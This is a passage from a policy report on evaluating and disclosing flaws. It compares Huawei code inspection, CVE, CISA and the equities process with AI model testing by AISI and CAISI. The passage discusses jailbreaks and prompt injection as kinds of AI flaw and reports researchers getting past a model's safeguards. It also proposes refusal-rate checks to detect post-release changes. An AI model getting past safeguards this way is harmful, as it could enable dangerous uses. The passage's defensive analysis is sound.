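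On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention match the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap may have been longer for some models, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two occasions in September when Anthropic did not submit a model.

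According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can now share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration. But the reversal gave AISI no new rights, and developers can decline to share.

Britain had capable inspectors in both cases, but a decision in Washington disrupted their work. The decision on Huawei imposed sanctions and new export rules, while the one affecting AISI was only a request.

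### Is the tested model the released one?

The developer of a closed model can change it between the test and the release, so AISI, like HCSEC, could end up with an accurate report on a version that nobody uses.

Some changes to a model after testing are welcome. If AISI finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer ought to fix them before release, and the released system will then differ from the one in AISI's report. So while HCSEC wanted the deployed code to match the code it had inspected, an AI evaluator should want a list of the differences and enough time to test the ones that matter.

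An evaluator also has to know which safeguards were on during a test. In June, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and could then use it to look for software vulnerabilities. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this discovery prompted the government's ban. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who gets past them, while testing it with safeguards shows how hard they are to get past. Only the second result becomes outdated if the developer later weakens a filter.

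The nearest thing to binary equivalence would be a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and settings, like the fingerprints in genuscreen's certification report. The developer would record one at the time of the test and another at release. Even if the two matched, someone would still have to check that the company's servers were running those files. Altering a single number also changes the fingerprint completely, so a mismatch cannot show whether the change is important.

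An evaluator without access to the servers can instead compare the model's behaviour before and after release. Suppose the model refuses 980 out of 1,000 dangerous requests before release and only 900 of the same requests afterwards. Chance would rarely shift the result by more than about 15, so something has changed. A result of 978 would be less informative, because the model may be the same or the developer may have changed something that affects only requests outside the test. This is the reverse of HCSEC's work, where a match was conclusive and a mismatch was hard to interpret.

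The evaluator should run the second round of requests through ordinary paid accounts that the developer cannot recognise as the evaluator's, the closest available equivalent to buying a router in a shop.

Huawei sent HCSEC incomplete code, perhaps because its staff thought it sensible to include only the features that Britain had bought. An AI developer might similarly leave out a tool because it seems irrelevant to the test. The evaluator should therefore also ask for a written list of everything in the product, including anything the developer has not provided.

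### Consent, contract or law

| | HCSEC | BSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Agreement between Huawei and the government | BSI Act | Developer's consent |
| Who chooses the product | NCSC, after consulting operators | BSI | AISI can test only what a developer agrees to share |
| What the examiner sees | Source code and equipment | Products on sale, and information from the maker | Models, often before release |
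| If the company refuses | It may lose British business | BSI may tell the public | AISI has no remedy |

Because AISI relies on developers' consent, it could start work without waiting for Parliament to legislate. Companies may also be franker with it than with a regulator, and Hannigan made the same argument about the NCSC. But a developer can end the arrangement without breaking any rule.

Access is more durable when a company must grant it to do business. HCSEC kept operating even as it published its harshest reports because Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain and Huawei's customers sat on HCSEC's oversight board. Britain had less leverage over equipment already in its networks because replacing it took years. It is therefore better to agree on access before a customer depends on the product.

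The British government could try this with AI. According to Butcher, it plans to use frontier models to defend its own departments against cyberattacks, so it will be a customer. Its contracts could require developers to give AISI early access by set deadlines and let it choose which models to test. They could also require developers to tell AISI immediately if another government asks them to withhold a model. But American developers need Britain less than Huawei did, and a contract with the British government would not protect them from an order from their own government.

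A law could cover developers that refuse to give access either voluntarily or by contract, but Britain does not seem close to passing one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that cannot agree how far its rules should go. The amendments Narayan was expected to announce in October would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not give AISI access to models.

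Enforcement would also be difficult. If an American developer refused to hand over a model, Britain could forbid its sale, but attackers abroad could still use it against British targets. A company forced to cooperate might also supply only the minimum. Huawei sent incomplete code for years even though it had agreed to cooperate, and HCSEC discovered this only because its analysts tried to rebuild the product.

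Britain could compel access most effectively after a model's release, when developers have British customers to lose and can no longer object that the model is secret. A narrow law could require developers to tell AISI what has changed in the model since AISI tested it, and to let AISI examine the system that the public uses. AISI would still need a developer's consent, or a contract, to examine the next model before release.

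## How norms for disclosing flaws were built

HCSEC could examine Huawei's code only because the company had agreed to it. But customers, students and professional researchers regularly find flaws without being invited to look, in products they own or websites they use, and the maker may not know about these flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) credits the cybersecurity community with 30 years of experience in handling such discoveries. The community's usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the maker privately, then publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline.

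### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose a student finds she can open the settings of her home router without a password by adding a certain word to its web address. A friend with the same model lets her try it on his, and it works there too. She writes down the steps and sends them privately to the manufacturer.

If the student gets no reply, she can turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to software makers for decades, and national agencies such as the BSI also do this. Coordinators know whom to contact and can help the two sides agree on a publication date. They are most useful when one flaw affects several companies. The router's faulty code may come from a supplier that also sells it to five other brands, and the student has no way of finding out which ones.

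The flaw also needs a name. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given publicly known flaws a number made up of a year and a serial number. Without that number, the manufacturer, a newspaper and a scanning program might all describe the router's flaw differently, and its owner could not be sure that the update he had installed fixed the problem he had read about. According to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), more than 530 organisations can assign these numbers, including software makers, research groups and national agencies. Each covers its own area, so the manufacturer may well number its own flaws. MITRE, a non-profit that runs the programme for the US government, handles requests that nobody else covers.

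The manufacturer now has to write and test a fix before the student's deadline. Project Zero, Google's team that searches for software flaws, normally gives manufacturers 90 days, and CERT/CC gives them 45. Once the update is ready, the manufacturer and the student announce the flaw. Criminals can also read the announcement and compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, so an owner who ignores the update is in more danger than before.

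The manufacturer has time to repair the router before most criminals hear about the flaw, and the student gets public credit and perhaps a cash reward, known as a bug bounty. The deadline gives her influence, because without it a company could ignore her report for years. Customers are better off than if she had published at once, but until the update arrives they remain exposed to anyone else who has found the flaw. Hardware flaws often need more time. The researchers who discovered ROCA told Infineon in February 2017 and waited until October to announce it.

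### The risk of prosecution

The student tested two routers with their owners' consent. Testing a company's website without its consent could have been a crime, even if she changed nothing and reported what she found. The main American law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids access "without authorization", which covers a researcher who bypasses a login page as well as a thief. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

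German law punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to data by overcoming its protection. Since 2007 it has also punished preparing for this by making or obtaining certain hacking tools, many of which security researchers also use. In 2021 Lilith Wittmann, a German researcher, found that a canvassing app of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) exposed personal data, and reported the flaw to the party and the BSI. The CDU filed a criminal complaint against her. It later apologised, and prosecutors dropped the case because the data had been open to anyone. But the Chaos Computer Club, a large association of German hackers, announced that it would no longer report flaws to the party, so the CDU probably lost some free security advice.

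In another case, a programmer looking into a fault for a client found a readable password in software from the company Modern Solution. The password opened a database with the details of about 700,000 online shoppers. A court in Jülich convicted him and fined him €3,000 in 2024, and a higher court upheld the verdict. Much of the argument was about whether a password that anyone could read in the program counted as protection, a question few researchers could answer before deciding whether to report a flaw.

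In November 2024 the German Justice Ministry published a bill to exempt researchers from criminal liability if they entered a system to find a flaw, did only what was necessary to find it, and intended to report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the BSI. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and parliament did not pass the bill. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty.

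### What CISA, the NCSC and the BSI added

In September 2020, CISA ordered every civilian federal agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how they can legally look for flaws in the agency's systems and report them (CISA, 2020). Agencies had to promise not to pursue legal action against researchers who made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Within two years, each policy had to cover all of the agency's internet-accessible systems. In July 2021, CISA opened a shared platform that receives reports for agencies and picks out the valid ones.

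The NCSC and the BSI have worked more as go-betweens. The NCSC accepts reports about British government websites when a researcher cannot reach the owner, and it publishes a toolkit to help organisations set up a reporting address and write a disclosure policy. A 2021 law made the BSI a general reporting office for flaws. It accepts anonymous reports, which helps researchers who fear prosecution but makes it harder for manufacturers to ask them questions.

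The best figures come from CISA's platform. CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) covers roughly the platform's first 18 months, and CyberMaterial's *CISA Remediates 870 Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2024) summarises the following year.

| | July 2021 to end of 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency programmes on the platform | 40 | 51 |
| Valid reports | Over 1,300 | 1,094 |
| Flaws repaired | 1,119 | About 870 |

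The platform received 7,058 submissions in 2023, of which only about 15 per cent were valid. Filtering out the rest is probably one of its most useful services for a small agency. Valid reports rose from a yearly rate of under 900 to nearly 1,100, but most of this growth seems to have come from new agencies. By a rough calculation, programmes averaged about 22 valid reports a year in both periods.

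According to SC Media's *CISA*, agencies took 38 days on average to deal with a flaw in the first period. The true average is probably higher, because this figure excludes the 15 per cent of flaws that agencies had not yet dealt with. CISA also lacked comparable figures from before the directive, when some agencies already accepted reports by email. The Record's *CISA touts ‘tremendous growth’ in vulnerability disclosure platform* gives CISA's estimate that the platform saved up to $4.35 million. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at the same amount in 2022, so CISA may have assumed that the platform prevented one breach.

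In November 2021, CISA began a list of flaws that attackers were known to have used, and ordered federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. Attackers use only a small fraction of all known flaws, so IT departments can use the list to decide what to fix first. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

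The list's effect on repair times is hard to measure. A flaw that criminals are using attracts news coverage and urgent warnings from the product's maker, so agencies would probably have repaired it sooner than other flaws anyway. A fairer test would compare repair times at federal agencies with those at similar organisations that CISA cannot command, before and after the order.

CISA (2026) replaced the order in June with one that lets agencies postpone less important repairs. Deadlines now depend on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days to repair the worst cases. They must also check whether somebody has already broken in, because a fix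 rarely removes an intruder (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). CISA gave agencies 180 days, until early December 2026, to comply.

### A global register with one payer

CISA's list and most commercial scanning tools identify flaws by their CVE numbers, but a single American agency pays for the programme. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding to run CVE would end the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, and CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* values the contract at $57.8 million. A CISA official later attributed the delay to a broad internal review of contracts and said the service had never stopped.

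Supporters of the programme announced a non-profit CVE Foundation almost at once. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes its statement that members of the CVE Board had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource with a single government sponsor. But Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the programme's future belonged to the agency.

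The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract so it no longer has a looming end date. According to unnamed sources, CVE has also become a protected line in CISA's budget.

Congress has not yet given the programme a basis in law. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) describes a proposed amendment that would create a 15-member board with seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments. Moira Bergen, who works for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that the law allows CISA to run CVE but does not require it to, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable. In July, the House Rules Committee kept the amendment from a vote. Lindsey Cerkovnik,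 who oversees CISA's work on CVE, would welcome legal recognition but fears that detailed rules would make the programme slower to adapt.

Europe has meanwhile taken on more of the work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began assigning CVE numbers in 2024 and since November 2025 has supervised other European organisations that assign them. It wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE. ENISA also has its own vulnerability database, but it uses CVE numbers, so it could not have replaced them if the programme's funding had run out.

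The scare did little direct damage, but it showed that a contract review in one country could interrupt a service used worldwide. Having several funders would make a sudden stop less likely, although they might argue about priorities or wait for one another to pay. A protected budget line is simpler, but it would last only as long as the United States wanted to keep it.

Besides funding, the programme now has problems with the number and quality of new entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) counts over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, partly because AI helps people find flaws. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one source and found that 54 described flaws made up with AI, though they had reached the US government's official database. CISA's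 plan promises better records, but Tom Alrich, an expert on software identifiers, complained to Starks that a growing share of new entries do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

Letting companies number the flaws in their own products spreads the work but creates a conflict of interest. A company could refuse to number an embarrassing flaw. Researchers can appeal within the programme, but only if they know how and have the patience. In October, the programme gave Flock, which makes surveillance cameras and licence plate readers, the power to number flaws in its own products. Kapko (2026) asked in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* whether the public should trust it.

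### Europe makes reporting a duty

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure as mainly voluntary until now. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has changed this for the most urgent cases. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations supporting open-source software have similar duties if they help develop such products.

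Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers file one report on a shared platform that ENISA set up. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the platform opened on time. The act's other technical rules follow in December 2027.

Governments may therefore learn of a flaw before customers can install a fix, and anyone who broke into the platform would find a list of working attacks. The law reduces this danger by requiring reports only of flaws known to have been exploited. According to the European Commission, a national response team can also delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional circumstances. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has shortened repair times.

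The act applies to products, so it covers an AI app on a phone more clearly than a model that people use only through a website.

### What counts as a flaw in an AI model

The student's router clearly has a flaw, but developers and researchers often disagree about which AI model failures deserve a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would have a flaw even if nobody had attacked it.

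Many companies define the flaws they want reported more narrowly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent of the companies had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Those that did were much keener to hear about some kinds of flaw than others.

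| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model by extracting its parameters or behaviour | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past the model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

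Google excluded jailbreaks from its programme partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning makes sense for protecting Google's customers from each other, but much less sense when a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, because the likely victims are not users. Companies almost always accepted reports about model copying, which threatens their own property.

Other reasons for exclusion are technical. Meta wanted flaws that researchers could reproduce consistently, which can be difficult because a model may answer the same request differently each time. OpenAI excluded some problems that it could not fix directly. Some excluded problems can still be reported, because Google and several other companies have separate channels for AI problems. But most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues studied concerned harmful content, which these policies often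 excluded. The researchers collected the policies up to August 2025, so some companies may have changed theirs since.

### When many models share a flaw

Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, much as one supplier's mistake can affect several brands of router. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors, so a researcher who wants every affected company to know must contact each one. Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports.

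In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standardised reports, legal protection for testers and a way of relaying reports along the supply chain. The FLARE-AI reporting system puts part of this into practice. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one form, with six required questions and up to 30 in total, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The system does not store reports centrally, which leaves less for thieves to steal. A demo is online. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

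AI flaws could also have shared identifiers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) considered what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. They thought the numbers might connect academics who find weaknesses in algorithms with the people who run systems based on them, since the two groups had no clear way to communicate. Three years later, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* found only two CVE entries for such flaws. A flaw in Cylance's AI-based malware detector, for example, never received a CVE number, although CERT/CC issued a notice about it in 2019.

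That paper proposed a separate register, called Common Flaws and Exposures, which could include problems such as biased results that don't fit well in a catalogue of security flaws. But a second register would need its own reliable funding, and many AI products also contain ordinary software flaws, so a single report might belong in both. Adding AI entries to CVE would avoid these problems, but it would give more work to a programme that already struggles with the quality of its records.

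### Publication without a patch

When a router manufacturer announces a flaw, customers can protect themselves by installing the update, but users of a closed AI model have nothing to install. Publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak before the developer has responded therefore mostly helps people who want to use it. Companies that have built products on the model need an early warning so they can add a filter or switch off a feature, but that warning can be private.

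Someone who finds a jailbreak could wait a fixed period, then publish which models it affects and what it allows, but leave out its wording. Keeping everything secret would remove the pressure on developers to fix the flaw by the deadline. Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model adds less danger, because anyone who has the parameters can usually train the safeguards away.

A register should record how often a jailbreak still works after the developer responds, rather than simply marking it as fixed. Further training and filters may stop only some variations of it, and closing the accounts of people who try it does not repair the model. Suppose testers write 100 variations, of which 60 work before the developer responds and four work afterwards. That is a large improvement, but the flaw remains, and the next version of the model could make other variations work again. The entry should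 give both numbers, with the date and the model version.

A report of a flaw can also harm an AI developer far more than most software makers, as the ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. Developers that expect such a reaction have less reason to invite outsiders to look for flaws.

### Protecting people who test AI models

A tester of a closed model has to use the developer's own service, whose terms often forbid the requests she needs to try. Even if nobody prosecutes her, the company can close her account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends a safe harbour that protects testers from account suspension as well as legal claims, provided they follow published rules, report responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. If there were a dispute, someone could decide afterwards whether the tester had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract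 without waiting for a new law.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 per cent of the others. But a company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, and it may not cover evidence that is illegal to possess. A tester who keeps a model-generated image of child abuse as proof could be committing a crime. FLARE-AI begins with a question about such material and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

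American legislators have paid little attention to testers so far. Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers, found in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that none of the ten bills it reviewed included a safe harbour for research done with AI. The bills regulate developers, but a developer that must plan for attacks "assisted by a foundation model", in the words of a Michigan bill, may block legitimate security work too. Executive Order 14409 tells the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting malicious people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not target good-faith researchers, but they would feel safer if it had mentioned them.

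### Who could coordinate AI reports

Two newer American schemes deal with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models. CVE has announced a pilot in which selected AI companies number the flaws their own models discover. Executive Order 14409 created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and patches. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government had promised too much, although the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

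CERT/CC and CISA accept reports about flaws in AI systems themselves, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew of these channels. AISI and CAISI could direct people to them with very little effort. They could also help coordinate disclosure, because they test models from several developers and can check whether a jailbreak for one model works on the others.

A developer that had given AISI an unreleased model to test might object if AISI told a competitor what it had found. AISI could ask every developer to agree in advance that it may warn others about a flaw that also affects their models, without revealing whose model it was testing. Developers would have some reason to accept, because each would also receive warnings from tests of its competitors' models.

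## When governments keep findings secret

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder wanting the flaw fixed, but an intelligence agency may prefer to leave it open. The NSA and GCHQ each defend their own country's computers and break into other people's, which often run the same software. A flaw in Windows that lets GCHQ read a terrorist's laptop could also let a criminal into a British hospital's computers, and Microsoft cannot fix it for the hospital without also fixing it for the terrorist. A government uses an equities process to decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for its own use.

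### The American and British panels

The United States has had an internal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws since 2010, and published a charter for it in November 2017. If, for example, an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in an office printer, the NSA reports it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA also runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The other participating agencies have five business days to object. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and a department that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

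Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the CIA, the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), Homeland Security, Commerce, the Treasury and State. The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, and whether users could protect themselves without a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police. It also considers how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

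GCHQ published its own process a year later. Its criteria are similar but fewer: whether anyone could fix the flaw, how badly the intelligence agencies need it, and how much danger it poses to British users.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of ten departments and agencies, led by a White House official | Technical panel from the intelligence agencies, then a GCHQ board |
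| Default | Disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases | Disclosure is in the national interest |
| Exceptions include | Flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations | Flaws that a partner has already assessed and shared; products that the maker no longer supports |
| Disputes go to | National Security Council | NCSC's chief executive, then GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary |
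| Review of flaws kept secret | Every year | At least every year |

Commerce and the Treasury can represent businesses on the American board, whereas the British process takes place mostly inside an intelligence agency. Britain partly makes up for this by giving the head of the NCSC, whose job is defence, the final decision in most disputes. In both countries, a flaw that an ally shared can bypass the panel, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

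The few published figures are incomplete. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had used those flaws first, or how dangerous the other 9 per cent were. In its first public count under the charter, the government listed 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, ten of which had first come before the panel in an earlier year. It did not say how many flaws were still secret.

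The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how likely somebody else is to find it. RAND, an American research institute, studied about 200 secret exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered roughly 6 per cent of such flaws within a year. Harvard researchers using different data put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws on their own, which have probably made rediscovery more likely.

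Germany was slower to set rules. The BSI answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees the domestic intelligence service and an agency that develops hacking tools for the police. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state must protect people from unknown flaws in their devices. It did not forbid authorities to keep such flaws secret, but it required the law to regulate how they weigh this duty against surveillance. The coalition that took office that year promised that the state would neither buy flaws nor leave them open, and that a more independent BSI would be in charge of getting them repaired. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing such a law. Since the BSI supplies half of DE-AISI's core staff, the new institute will also need to decide whether to disclose any way it finds around a model's safeguards or keep it secret for surveillance.

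### WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over another machine on the network without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years.

Somebody then stole EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA tools since August 2016. The agency evidently warned Microsoft, which released a fix for the flaw on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, criminals whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England,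 it disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

Far fewer machines would probably have been vulnerable to WannaCry if Microsoft had known about the flaw in 2012, because most organisations replace or update their computers at some point in five years. In the NSA's defence, the fix was 59 days old when WannaCry spread, so the attack mainly hit organisations that had not installed it. Some of them would have ignored an earlier fix too.

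WannaCry also undermines one of the British exceptions. GCHQ exempts products that their makers no longer support, on the grounds that nobody is likely to repair them. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, yet it issued an emergency fix for it within about a day of the attack. The NCSC seems to have recognised this by 2019, when it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, another flaw that could have let an attack spread between old Windows computers. Microsoft again repaired XP.

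The NSA had apparently assumed it could keep a secret. AI evaluation bodies should be wary of the same assumption, because they will accumulate working jailbreaks and attack programs that a thief would want. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

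### The random numbers that NIST approved

Unlike the accidental flaw that EternalBlue exploited, the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG was probably deliberate. The NSA had contributed this method for generating random numbers, which was one of four in a standard that NIST published in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a curve. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result's first coordinate. It then multiplies P by s, and the first coordinate of that result becomes the next s.

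This is secure if P and Q have no known connection. But whoever chose them could have picked a number d and set P = d × Q. That person could then take some output and try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits to recover the point s × Q. Multiplying this point by d gives d × s × Q, which equals s × P and reveals the next internal number. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can calculate d from P and Q in any practical amount of time, or prove that somebody knows it.

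Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. NIST left the method in the standard for six years, until newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. The NSA has never admitted to a back door, although its former research director later wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers showed that one was possible.

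Even a back door that only its maker can use is dangerous, because someone else can alter it for their own use. Juniper, an American manufacturer of network equipment, used the method in its firewalls with its own value for Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that value in Juniper's code, probably with one whose d they knew, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change three years later.

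NIST had its cryptographic work reviewed by outside experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book. In their 2014 reports, they criticised NIST for relying too much on the NSA's expertise. They accepted that NIST would keep consulting the NSA, as the law requires, but concluded that it needed enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

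In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing standards, including a commitment to acknowledge the NSA's contributions publicly. That year it also opened a competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, in which cryptographers from around the world submitted methods and attacked each other's. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet standardised it, so the discovery did little harm.

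### Classified tests for AI models

Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, NIST again advises while the NSA decides, this time on which AI models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold and the tests are classified, and the order gives no public definition of the term. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days are not enough to find the risks. Outsiders cannot check whether the criteria are too narrow because they are secret.

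The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of AI developers such as OpenAI. CAISI could give a useful second opinion if it had enough experts, which is what the 2014 reviewers wanted for NIST's cryptographers.

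CAISI's public work has shrunk instead. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. Later that month Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two of Trump's advisers about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown American businesses which models had serious security weaknesses. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so even the company that built a model might not see the full results.

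By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The White House, which had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, did not answer ABC's specific questions about the center. Some work still reaches the public through companies. In October, Scale, an AI company, published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as the first from Scale's partnership with the center. A published test helps other evaluators, but they cannot learn from it what the government found when it tested a particular model.

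### Sixty pages

The rules of the scheme are secret too. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished its voluntary framework for testing models but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House invited industry to a meeting about it the next day. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. A small developer may therefore not know whether its next model would qualify.

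Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but had blacked out nearly everything of interest. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages.

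On 30 October the government refused to release any of the main documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the official list of withheld material, totalling 30 records and 60 pages.

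| Withheld record | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order of May 2026, covering the legal authority for the scheme | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may see a model before release | 46 pages | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

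The earliest of the 28 messages is from 25 June, so officials seem to have been approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government withheld its legal reasoning on the ordinary ground that drafts and legal advice are confidential. It did not claim that publication would endanger national security, which would have been a much stronger reason for leaving developers to guess whether the scheme has a basis in law.

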